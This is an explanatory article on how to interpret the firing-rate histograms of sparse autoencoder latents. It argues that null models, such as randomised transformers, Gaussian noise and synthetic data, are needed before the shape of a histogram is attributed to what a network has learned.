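# What random networks and synthetic data show about the firing rates of sparse autoencoder latents

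## Firing-rate histograms and the need for a control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers fit to the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few recurring parts. Each part belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent. A latent stays at zero on most text and fires on the rest, and a firing-rate histogram shows how many latents fire at each rate. Since 2023 researchers have used the shape of this histogram to judge whether an SAE has worked, and sometimes to draw conclusions about the underlying language model. The second use needs a control, because an SAE fitted to a network that has learned nothing also has a histogram, and the language model's histogram means little without that comparison.

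### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) analysed vectors from a one-layer transformer, each with 512 entries, one for each neuron. Single neurons made poor units of analysis. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are in use at once, because overlapping directions then interfere little with each other.

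An SAE tries to undo the packing. Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let m be the number of latents, which is the SAE's width and is usually much larger than n. The encoder computes the latents' values:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

So each latent has an encoder direction (a row of W_e), which decides when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of W_d), which it adds to the reconstruction. Training looks for the weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

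‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity. Neither term depends on what the latents mean or on how the rest of the network uses x.

The average number of latents active on one token is the L0. Designs have multiplied (Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list more than a dozen in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*), but four ways of keeping L0 low matter here:

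- The L1 penalty is the λ‖f‖₁ above, which discourages firing indirectly and also shrinks the activations that remain.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b tokens, so that the number per token varies while the average stays at k.
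- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold below which its value becomes zero, and penalises L0 itself.

### From firings to a histogram

The firing rate of a latent, or its density, is the share of tokens on which its value is not zero. A barely positive activation counts as much as a strong one. Rates differ so widely between latents that the plot needs a logarithmic axis, as a toy case makes plain. Suppose an SAE has ten latents and an experimenter runs it over a million tokens:

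| Number of latents | Tokens on which each fires | Firing rate | log₁₀ of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.005 | −2.3 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.0004 | −3.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.000003 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

On an ordinary axis with bins 0.1 wide, nine of the ten latents would fall in the first bin. On the logarithmic axis with bins one unit wide, the histogram has a peak of four latents between −4 and −3, two latents between −3 and −2, two far to the left, and one near the top of the scale. The silent latent cannot be plotted on this axis, so the experimenter has to count it separately.

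The rates in such a table always add up to L0, since both totals count the same firings, one latent by latent and the other token by token. The mean firing rate is therefore L0 divided by the width, for any SAE on any data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) fits a TopK SAE with k = 32 and 4,096 latents, and reports that the average rate matches 32/4096, or about 0.0078. This match confirms that the code works, but an SAE of the same size and k would give the same number on pure noise. The paper also describes its histogram as smooth and long-tailed with no dead latents, and takes this as a sign of "stable and well-utilized sparse feature representations". It may be, but that depends on whether noise would have produced a long tail too.

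### What readers have taken from the shape

Bricken and colleagues turned to firing-rate histograms because they lacked an equivalent of the test loss that most machine-learning projects use to measure progress. They first tried a measure of the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They settled on a mixture of manual inspection, reconstruction error, toy models with known answers, and firing rates. They hypothesized that language models contain many features with a wide range of frequencies, and that the rare ones are harder for an SAE to find because they appear less often in its training data. A good SAE should then recover many features, including very rare ones. The histogram measures this through the number of live latents and the lowest firing rate among them. The team found these "a decent proxy for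 subjective autoencoder performance", good enough for quick comparisons between runs, but warned that much about the distribution remained unexplained.

They also saw that wider SAEs contained rarer latents, and took this to suggest that they had not exhausted the transformer's features. But some of that trend is expected from arithmetic alone, because if the width grows 32-fold and L0 stays about the same, the mean firing rate has to fall about 32-fold, whether or not there are rarer features to find.

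The best-known of these early histograms is from a run labelled A/16. It has two main peaks, one near a rate of 10⁻⁷ and the other near 10⁻⁵, and the second may divide into peaks near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The people who inspected the latents could interpret almost all of those in the higher-rate group and almost none in the lower-rate group. Bricken and colleagues called the lower-rate group the ultralow-density cluster and thought it was an artifact of SAE training, though a replication published with the paper suggested otherwise.

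People have also interpreted other parts of the plot. The centre seems to give the frequency of a typical feature. It sits well below the mean rate because a few latents that fire often raise the mean but hardly move the centre of a logarithmic plot. In the toy case, the nine live latents have a mean rate of about 0.024, while the average of their logarithms corresponds to a rate of about 0.0005. The spread, in powers of ten, seems to measure how varied the features are, and a long tail of rare latents looks like a set of specialised concepts.

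The dense latents are at the right-hand end of the histogram. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and argues, in a continuing dispute, that they are not by-products of training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in their SAEs of width 131,000 fired that often, which is fewer than 80 latents per SAE. Dense latents are therefore nearly invisible in a histogram of latents, even when they account for much of the firing. In the toy case, one latent in ten supplies almost 95% of L0.

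Dead latents, which never fire on the evaluation data, are usually a sign of wasted capacity. Their number depends heavily on the training recipe. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. With a different initialisation and an extra loss term, only 7% were dead, even in an SAE with 16 million latents fitted to OpenAI's model GPT-4. The number also depends on how many tokens are used in the evaluation. A latent with a true rate of 10⁻⁷ fires on average once in ten million tokens, and if its firings are independent, it has a more than one in three chance of not firing at all in a sample of that size. Much of the left-hand peak of A/16 would count as dead in such a sample.

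### Zipf's law

Text brings a wide spread of frequencies with it before any network has touched it. Zipf's law, as Linders and Louwerse (2022) set it out in *Zipf’s law revisited*, relates the frequency f of a word to its rank r in a list that runs from the commonest word to the rarest:

f(r) = C / r^s

C is a constant, and the exponent s is close to 1 for words. If s = 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the third most common occurs a third as often. The law is approximate. Very rare words follow a steeper slope, with an exponent above two, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English books, and one version passed a goodness-of-fit test on somewhat more than 40% of them.

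In an idealised vocabulary of 50,000 words with s exactly 1, the most common word makes up about 9% of the text and the rarest about two words in a million. Nine words have rates within a factor of ten of the highest, the next tenfold band holds 90, and the two after that hold 900 and 9,000. An SAE with one latent for each word would therefore have a histogram nearly five powers of ten wide, with most latents towards the rare end, and its shape would not depend on anything a network had learned.

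The exponent affects forecasts of how many features larger SAEs will discover. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), so 1 + α corresponds to Zipf's s. It also assumes that the error on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents represent it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE of width N discovers grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because many of the added latents refine the representation of common features. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, doubling the width yields about 68% more features. An estimate of α from an existing SAE's histogram is reliable only if the histogram reflects the network's features.

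### The logic of a null model

A null model is a version of an experiment that lacks the thing to be detected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The salmon served as a null model, and the result showed that the statistics were at fault.

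For neural networks the paper recommends running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. Choose a statistic T, such as the spread of the firing rates, and compute it for the trained network and for B randomised ones. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks whose T is at least as large as the trained one's) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

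The other layers also contain grammatical information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that a transformer looks up for each token before it does anything else, and it survives a pass through random layers. The probes therefore found real information that the layers above the embeddings had not created. Similarly, a firing rate that is the same with and without training cannot by itself show what training produced, but it may still describe the data accurately. If a latent fires on every "the", its rate is correct in both a trained network and a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a random network still does simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe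 this computation faithfully.

Resemblance on a logarithmic plot is not enough to call two firing-rate histograms the same, because a factor of two spans only about a third of a unit on a base-10 axis. A similar question arose with Zipf's law. Some had argued that the law is uninformative about language because random typing, with the space bar marking the ends of words, also gives a nearly straight line of frequency against rank. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) applied three statistical tests in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* and found that the ranks from real and random texts were inconsistent.

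### Four sources of the shape

Bricken and colleagues observed that activations reflect both the data and the model's transformation of the data, and they ran an early control with shuffled weights. For firing rates a finer division is useful. The text contributes the frequencies of its words and topics. The architecture contributes whatever a transformer does to its input with any weights at all, such as mixing information between positions. Training contributes what the network has learned. The SAE contributes its width, its sparsity rule and the accidents of its own optimisation. Each kind of control takes away something different:

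| Control | What it removes | What can still shape the histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with randomised weights | The network's training | Text, architecture, SAE |
| Trained transformer with random noise in place of token embeddings | The text | Architecture, training, SAE |
| Random dictionary on a trained transformer | The SAE's learned directions | Text, architecture, training, the SAE's width and sparsity rule |
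| Synthetic data with planted features | Text, architecture and training | The SAE and the frequencies that the experimenter chose |

The removals are often partial. Heap and colleagues randomise some of their transformers completely but keep the trained embeddings in others. Shuffling the tokens of a text destroys its word order but keeps its word frequencies. Random dictionaries have served as a baseline since at least 2024, when Rajamanoharan and colleagues included a randomly initialised SAE in a test of how well a language model could explain latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines.

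Synthetic data provide a known right answer, which no language model can. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) sets how often each ground-truth feature fires and records every firing, so it can compare the L0 of the latents with that of the features and score each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. However, the data are only as realistic as their design. Synthetic data are also the only entry in the table that removes the architecture, but they remove the rest of the network too. No experiment can keep a network's training and discard its architecture, so the effects of the two are hard to separate completely. Subtracting a random network's histogram from a trained network's does not isolate what was learned either, because training works on the text through the architecture, and the effects of training, text and architecture do not simply add up.

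## What a histogram looks like when there are no features to find

### The mean comes from the settings

Some properties of a firing-rate histogram follow from the SAE's settings and hold for any input. The simplest is the mean rate, which is L0/m for an SAE with m latents because the rates add up to L0. Heap and colleagues mostly used TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. For Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries, that makes 49,152 latents and a mean rate of 32/49,152, or about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. Any million tokens produce 32 million firings, an average of about 651 per latent.

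With TopK, k and the number of latents almost completely determine the mean firing rate. Barring a coding error, the mean rate in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* could not have been above 32/4096, and it could have been lower only if some tokens had fewer than 32 positive pre-activations (the encoder's outputs before the ReLU). *Beyond SAEs* (2026) likewise reports an L0 of 32 ± 0.0 across training seeds for TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small. The number of dead latents, which k does not fix, did vary between seeds, with 27 ± 3.4 at one width and 91 ± 6.0 at another.

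With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, training determines L0, but the mean firing rate is still L0/m. The same is true of planted features. In *SynthSAEBench*, the firing probabilities of the 16,384 ground-truth features add up to 34, so their L0 is 34 and their mean rate is about 0.002.

*Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, reports the leftward shift of histograms as SAEs get wider and describes it as expected because k stays at 50. Since the rates add up to L0, at most L0/r latents can have a rate above r. With k = 32, at most 320 of 49,152 latents (0.65%) can fire on over 10% of tokens. *Llama Scope* aims to keep such dense latents below 2% of the total. Its narrower SAEs have 32,768 latents and k = 50, so at most 500 latents (1.5%) can be that dense, and a TopK SAE of that size would meet the target even without training.

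The identity fixes the mean firing rate but not how the firings are divided among the latents, so the average of the logarithms can vary. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits SAEs to numerical representations of scientific abstracts. With k = 32 and 6,144 latents, the logarithm of the mean rate has to be −2.28, but the reported log density is −2.78 for one collection of abstracts and −2.67 for the other. The gap measures how unequal the rates are. If the rates were lognormal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve, gaps of this size would imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 powers of ten.

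### Firing rates from Gaussian noise

Inequality does not require features either. Suppose that the activation vectors x are Gaussian noise with mean zero. Latent j has an encoder direction w_j, and its pre-activation a_j = w_j · x is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too. Its standard deviation, or spread, s_j depends on the length of w_j and on how strongly the noise varies in that direction. If the latent fires whenever a_j exceeds a threshold t, its firing rate is

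p_j = Q(t/s_j)

where Q(u) is the normal upper tail, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. With t = 4, three latents with fairly similar spreads have very different rates:

| Spread s | t/s | Firing rate | Chance of no firing in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | practically zero |
| 1 | 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 97% |

The largest spread is only 1.7 times the smallest, but the rates differ by a factor of about 4,600 because Q(u) falls roughly as e^(−u²/2). Far out in the tail, a small change in u therefore changes the firing rate a lot. At t/s = 4, raising the spread by 1% raises the rate by about 18%. The last column uses the cut-off in *Llama Scope*, which counts a latent as inactive if it never fires in 100,000 tokens. The third latent would usually count as inactive, although it differs from the first only in having a somewhat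 smaller spread.

If all the spreads are equal, the histogram is a single spike, blurred only by sampling error. If instead the logarithms of the spreads follow a bell curve centred on s = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical latent's spread is within about 10% of the centre. The median rate is then 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the middle 95% of latents have rates from about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, a range of almost three powers of ten. On a logarithmic axis, the histogram is close to a bell curve but has a longer tail on the rare side, because the same percentage change in spread changes the rate by a larger factor when the spread is small. A long tail of rare latents can therefore appear even when there are no specialised concepts for them to represent.

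Spreads that differ by 10% are easy to get. Choose encoder directions of length one at random in a space of n dimensions. If the noise is equally strong in every dimension, all the spreads are the same. Otherwise let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the noise along its principal axes, and let

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

which is n when the variances are equal and approaches 1 when one axis dominates. The relative standard deviation of the spreads is then approximately √((1/D − 1/n)/2). For n = 768 and D = 50 it comes to about 10%. Encoder biases add to the inequality. A bias that brings the threshold one standard deviation closer, from four to three, makes a latent fire about 40 times as often.

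This illustration assumes that the activations are Gaussian, which those of real transformers may not be, that the directions are fixed without regard to the data, and that all latents share one threshold. It does not assume that the latents are independent, since correlations between them affect how many fire together on a token but not how often each one fires. The shared threshold is realistic for BatchTopK SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that after training, these SAEs replace the selection of the largest activations with a single threshold θ, estimated from the training batches, and a latent is active when its pre-activation exceeds θ. In JumpReLU SAEs, each latent has its own threshold, which can also make firing rates differ.

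### Competition and training

Under TopK the threshold varies from token to token, because it lies just below the kth largest pre-activation. Doubling all the pre-activations on a token doesn't change which latents fire, so a latent's firing rate depends on the spread of its pre-activations relative to those of the other latents. TopK also makes exactly k latents fire on noise, even when no value stands out, provided at least k pre-activations are positive.

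For a rough calculation, suppose there are 49,152 latents, k = 32, and a third of the latents have each of the three spreads in the table. With this many latents, the cut-off moves relatively little from token to token if their directions are not too similar, so a fixed threshold approximates it fairly well. Keeping 32 latents active on average requires a threshold of about 3.85. The three groups then fire at rates of about 1.9 × 10⁻³, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁷, and the group with the largest spread accounts for 97% of all firings. The mean rate is 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, but none of the latents fires at that rate. If all the spreads were equal, the threshold would be 3.2 standard deviations and every latent would fire at roughly the mean rate.

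Training changes the latents' directions, which the formula assumes are fixed, and this could widen or narrow the histogram. On noise that is equally strong in every direction, no direction helps the reconstruction more than another, so there is little pressure towards large inequalities. On uneven noise, turning latents towards the strong axes reduces the error most, which changes the spreads. TopK adds a feedback loop. A latent outside the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction and so receives no gradient from it, which gives a latent that starts out rare few chances to change. Dead latents accumulate this way, and the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues used counteracts the process. The formula can't show which effect is larger. Testing that would require fitting an SAE directly to Gaussian vectors. In the Gaussian control that Heap and colleagues ran, the noise instead replaces the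 token embeddings and passes through the trained model's layers before it reaches the SAE.

The firing rates of biological neurons also vary widely, and their distribution is often close to lognormal. *A Markov model for the temporal dynamics of balanced random networks* describes a theory by Roxin and colleagues in which neurons with random connections receive Gaussian inputs and respond exponentially to them. Their firing rates are therefore lognormal, because the exponential of a Gaussian variable is lognormal. Recordings in *Lognormal firing rate distribution reveals prominent fluctuation–driven regime in spinal motor networks* support this mechanism. The neurons' voltages were normally distributed, their response curves were steeper than linear, and their firing rates were skewed.

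Units may fire at different rates even when training pushes them all towards the same rate. In SAILnet, a model of the visual cortex in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, the learning rules give every unit the same target rate. After training on patches of natural images, its 1,536 units had a broad range of mean rates that a lognormal described well. Natural images are highly structured, so this is not a null model, but it suggests that a training objective that favours equal use does not guarantee a narrow histogram.

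### Why heavy tails are common

A distribution has a heavy tail if values far above the typical one are much more common than in a bell curve. Word frequencies are the classic example, but many unrelated processes also produce heavy tails, so a heavy-tailed distribution of firing rates does not by itself show that an SAE has found something language-like.

Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, worked out the example of random typing. A monkey hits the space bar with probability p, never twice in a row, and otherwise hits one of A letter keys at random. Any particular word of i letters then has probability

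p(1 − p)^(i−1) / A^i

Each extra letter divides this probability by A/(1 − p). It also multiplies the number of possible words by A, and so multiplies a word's rank in the frequency list by about A. Probability therefore falls as a power of rank, with exponent

s = 1 − log(1 − p) / log A

For 26 letters and p = 0.18, roughly the figure for English, s is 1.06. For three letters and the same p, it is 1.18. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) extends the result to keyboards where some letters are more likely than others.

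Random typing is a poor model of language in other respects. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that the lengths of real words do not follow the exponential distribution that random typing produces, and that real words of the same length differ greatly in frequency. Together with the tests by Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, this is a good reason to reject random typing as an explanation of Zipf's law. But a slope near −1 is still not evidence of meaning, because a process with no meaning in it also produces one. A histogram of firing rates does not record the finer details that distinguish real language from random typing.

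A more general account starts from mixtures. *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013) showed that Zipf-like distributions arise when an unobserved variable affects the whole system. Some physicists had read Zipf's law as a sign that a system sits at a critical point, a finely balanced state between two phases, and the result made that unnecessary. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, gave a simpler and broader version. They define the energy of an observation as E = −log P, so that rare observations have high energy, and derive

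log r(E) = E + log P_S(E)

Here r(E) is the rank of an observation with energy E, and P_S is a smoothed version of the distribution of energies. Zipf's law holds exactly if the last term is constant, and approximately if that term varies little compared with the range of E. The energies have to cover a wide range, but they need not cover it evenly.

A single homogeneous process usually gives a narrow band of energies. Mixing several such processes gives a wide range if their bands are in different places. For words, Aitchison and colleagues take the hidden variable to be the part of speech. There are only a few conjunctions, each used often, and many nouns, each used rarely. Neither group follows Zipf's law on its own, but all the words together do. Differences between the average energies of the parts of speech account for 58% of the variance in energy. Miller's monkey fits the same scheme,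 with word length as the hidden variable. All words of one length are equally likely, and the power law appears only when the lengths are mixed.

The Gaussian illustration also has this structure. Latents with the same spread form a spike in the histogram, and mixing latents with different spreads makes it wide. A wide histogram therefore shows that latents differ in something that affects their firing rates. That could be the variance of the activations in their encoder directions, the frequency of the words they respond to, or something the network has learned. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014), an early version of the work, argues that Zipf's law makes a hidden variable likely, but allows that city sizes may follow the law because of random growth alone.

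Aitchison and colleagues also show how to check a proposed explanation. They tested whether sequence length was the hidden variable in a set of antibody sequences from 14 zebrafish. Length explained less than half of the variance in energy in 12 of the fish, and sequences of a single length already followed Zipf's law, so mixing lengths contributed little. One could run the same test on an SAE by grouping latents by the spread of their pre-activations and measuring how much of the variance in log firing rate the groups explain. If they explained most of it, concepts would not be needed to explain the width of the histogram.

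### Telling a power law from a lognormal

Some SAE researchers claim more specifically that firing rates follow a power law, meaning that the probability density of a rate x is proportional to x^(−α). (Zipf's law with exponent s corresponds to α = 1 + 1/s, so words have α near 2.) In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) fitted straight lines to the logarithms of firing frequencies from three TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, using 100,000 tokens. The slopes were between −1.00 and −1.20, and the lines explained 87% to 89% of the variance, although the rarest latents fell well below them. Peter and Søgaard took the agreement between the three sizes as strong evidence for a power law. However, they had set k in proportion to the width, which gave all three SAEs the same mean firing rate, 0.0039.

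*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) applies a similar test to an SAE for image retrieval. Straight-line fits explained 92% to 97% of the variance in seven image collections, which the paper describes as "confirming genuine heavy-tailed structure". The fitted exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32, which is wide if a single law describes all seven collections.

A high share of explained variance is weak evidence of a power law, because data that follow other distributions can produce it too. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. The fitted slope can also be badly wrong. For 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5, fitting a line to the histogram gave estimates of α between 1.2 and 1.5.

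The lognormal is the hardest alternative to rule out. On log-log axes its density is a parabola whose slope changes by 2.3/σ² per power of ten, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. The change is about 0.6 when σ = 2 but only 0.14 when σ = 4, so a wide lognormal looks almost straight over the range a typical data set covers. In the Gaussian illustration with 10% variation, σ is about 1.7.

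Clauset and colleagues recommend three steps:

1. Estimate α and the value x_min above which the power law is supposed to hold. For a given x_min and n values above it, the estimate for continuous data is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min). Choose the x_min that minimises the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit each one afresh, and record its largest gap. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. Reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial sets give a p-value accurate to two decimal places.
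3. Compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with that under alternatives such as the lognormal. A second p-value indicates whether the difference is large enough to trust. If it is not, the data favour neither.

They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed the second step. The third step rarely distinguished the power law from the lognormal, and it ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads. They considered the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* the only convincing power law of the 24, but even for that data set the comparison with the lognormal had a p-value of 0.69, which by their own rule favours neither distribution.

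For an SAE, the values x_i would be the numbers of tokens on which each live latent fires, which are whole numbers, so the discrete version of the estimate applies. Clauset and colleagues found that locating x_min well takes about 1,000 values above it. With k = 32, the ceiling on frequent latents means that 1,000 of them can exceed a given rate only if that rate is at most 0.032. No rate can exceed 1, so the alternatives should include a power law with a cut-off at the top, which fitted almost a dozen of the 24 data sets clearly better than the pure law. The token sample has to be large, since a latent with a rate of 10⁻⁵ fires only about ten times in a million tokens, with a random error of roughly a third. The p-values would be approximate, because calculating them assumes that the latents are independent draws, but under TopK one latent's firing can keep another from firing.

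Passing all three steps would establish the form of the distribution but not its cause. To attribute the form to the network's training, a researcher would have to run the same procedure on an SAE fitted to a randomised network and compare the results, including the estimates of α and x_min.

The procedure also covers only values above x_min, so it leaves out the rare latents, which are the ones that matter for forecasts about wider SAEs. Zipf's law and the lognormal differ greatly in how many rare features they predict. Under Zipf's law with s = 1, each tenfold lower band of rates contains ten times as many features. A lognormal with a median of 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of one power of ten puts only about 2% of features below 10⁻⁷.

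## Autoencoders fitted to transformers with randomised weights

Bricken and colleagues fitted an SAE to a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights in 2023, and Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to randomised language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in 2025. Both teams mainly wanted to know whether the latents were interpretable, so their results provide mostly indirect evidence about firing rates.

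### The shuffled one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues worried that their latents might describe the text and not the network. Correlations in the text persist through the first part of a transformer, so an SAE could find interpretable latents that are only patterns in the data, expressed in different coordinates. To check, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained transformer and fitted an SAE to the shuffled network's activations. Shuffling keeps every individual weight, including any unusually large ones, and changes only their arrangement. Any difference between the SAEs fitted to the trained and shuffled networks therefore cannot come from one network having larger weights than the other.

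Many latents of the shuffled network fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code or LaTeX, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training a network "creates a richer structure in its activations than the distribution of tokens" does alone.

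They also had an argument that did not involve the shuffled network. If a latent fires on Arabic script and also makes the network predict more Arabic script, the fitting procedure cannot have produced that agreement, because the SAE's loss does not depend on what the rest of the network does with the activations. One of their latents did both. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and removing the latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic text.

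To test such effects on many latents, they had Anthropic's language model Claude read an explanation of each latent and judge which tokens the latent would make more likely. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its neurons, and 0.5 for the shuffled network's latents. This is good evidence that the trained network uses what its latents represent. But it is not evidence about firing rates, because a latent's firing rate depends only on the activations and the encoder. Two latents can fire on exactly the same tokens even if only one of them affects the network's predictions.

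In a different automated test, Claude wrote an explanation of when each latent fires and then used it to predict the latent's activations on new text. Unexpectedly, the shuffled network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's. This was because they fell into two groups, single-token latents and latents that fired on unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues called a latent single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The trained network had such latents too, but the shuffled network had more of them, and they fired more consistently on the same token, even when they fired weakly. Claude could predict these almost perfectly. Among the other latents, the trained network's scored higher, and the shuffled network's scored about as well as single neurons.

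Human ratings favoured the trained network, partly because of the scoring scale. Up to three of its 14 points were for a latent's effects on the network's predictions. Shuffled latents got none of these points, so even a perfectly clear single-token latent among them could score at most 11.

### The Pythia experiments

Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran the control on a much larger scale. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted SAEs to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They fitted an SAE at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the one-billion-parameter model, and every fourth layer of the largest. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a large collection of web text.

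They removed the training in three ways, which leave different things in place. The 2023 shuffle is included for comparison:

| Network | What remains of training |
|---|---|
| Step-0 | Nothing. These are the weights Pythia had before training began. |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, plus the trained embedding and unembedding matrices |
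| Shuffled (2023) | Every weight in each matrix, in a random order |

The version that keeps the trained embeddings still contains learned information, because those embeddings place related words near each other. The step-0 version has no learned information, but its weights may differ in size from trained weights. The sizes of the weights in different layers determine how much of the residual stream vector comes from the original embedding and how much from later layers. Re-randomising with a matched mean and variance is meant to remove the difference in size. By several measures, the re-randomised networks were closer to the trained one than step-0 was, most visibly in the total activation of the latents in the larger models.

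In all of these networks, a token has the same embedding every time it occurs. Heap and colleagues' noise control lacks this property because it gives a trained network fresh noise in place of each embedding.

The SAEs had k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream. This gave 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest, so the mean firing rates were about 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. For a given model size, the mean is the same for the trained network and all the randomised ones.

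### Reconstruction and interpretability scores

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activation vectors that an SAE's reconstruction reproduces. On this measure and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, the randomised networks generally scored closer to the trained network than to the noise control, which often scored far lower. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a random network's activations fairly well. This may be because random layers preserve or even strengthen sparse structure in their input, as results from toy models in the same paper suggest.

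To measure interpretability, the team sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a version of the language model Llama-3.1-70B explain when each one fires. They then tested the explanations with a method called fuzzing, in which the same model is given passages with some tokens marked and must use the explanation to predict whether the latent fires on those tokens. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

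Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained network narrowed as the models grew. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5.

Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific in wider SAEs, which would make them easier to classify. Width grew with model size in their experiments, eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But when they varied only the width in the 160-million-parameter model, also eightfold, from 16 to 128 latents per dimension, the evaluation metrics stayed stable. Width is therefore probably not the main cause of the trend.

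Other checks, such as training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, changed the results little. In the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and k = 4 had clearly worse reconstructions than the standard SAEs but similar interpretability scores. Their mean firing rate was four times as high (4/4,096 against 32/131,072), so the scores are weak evidence of how often latents fire.

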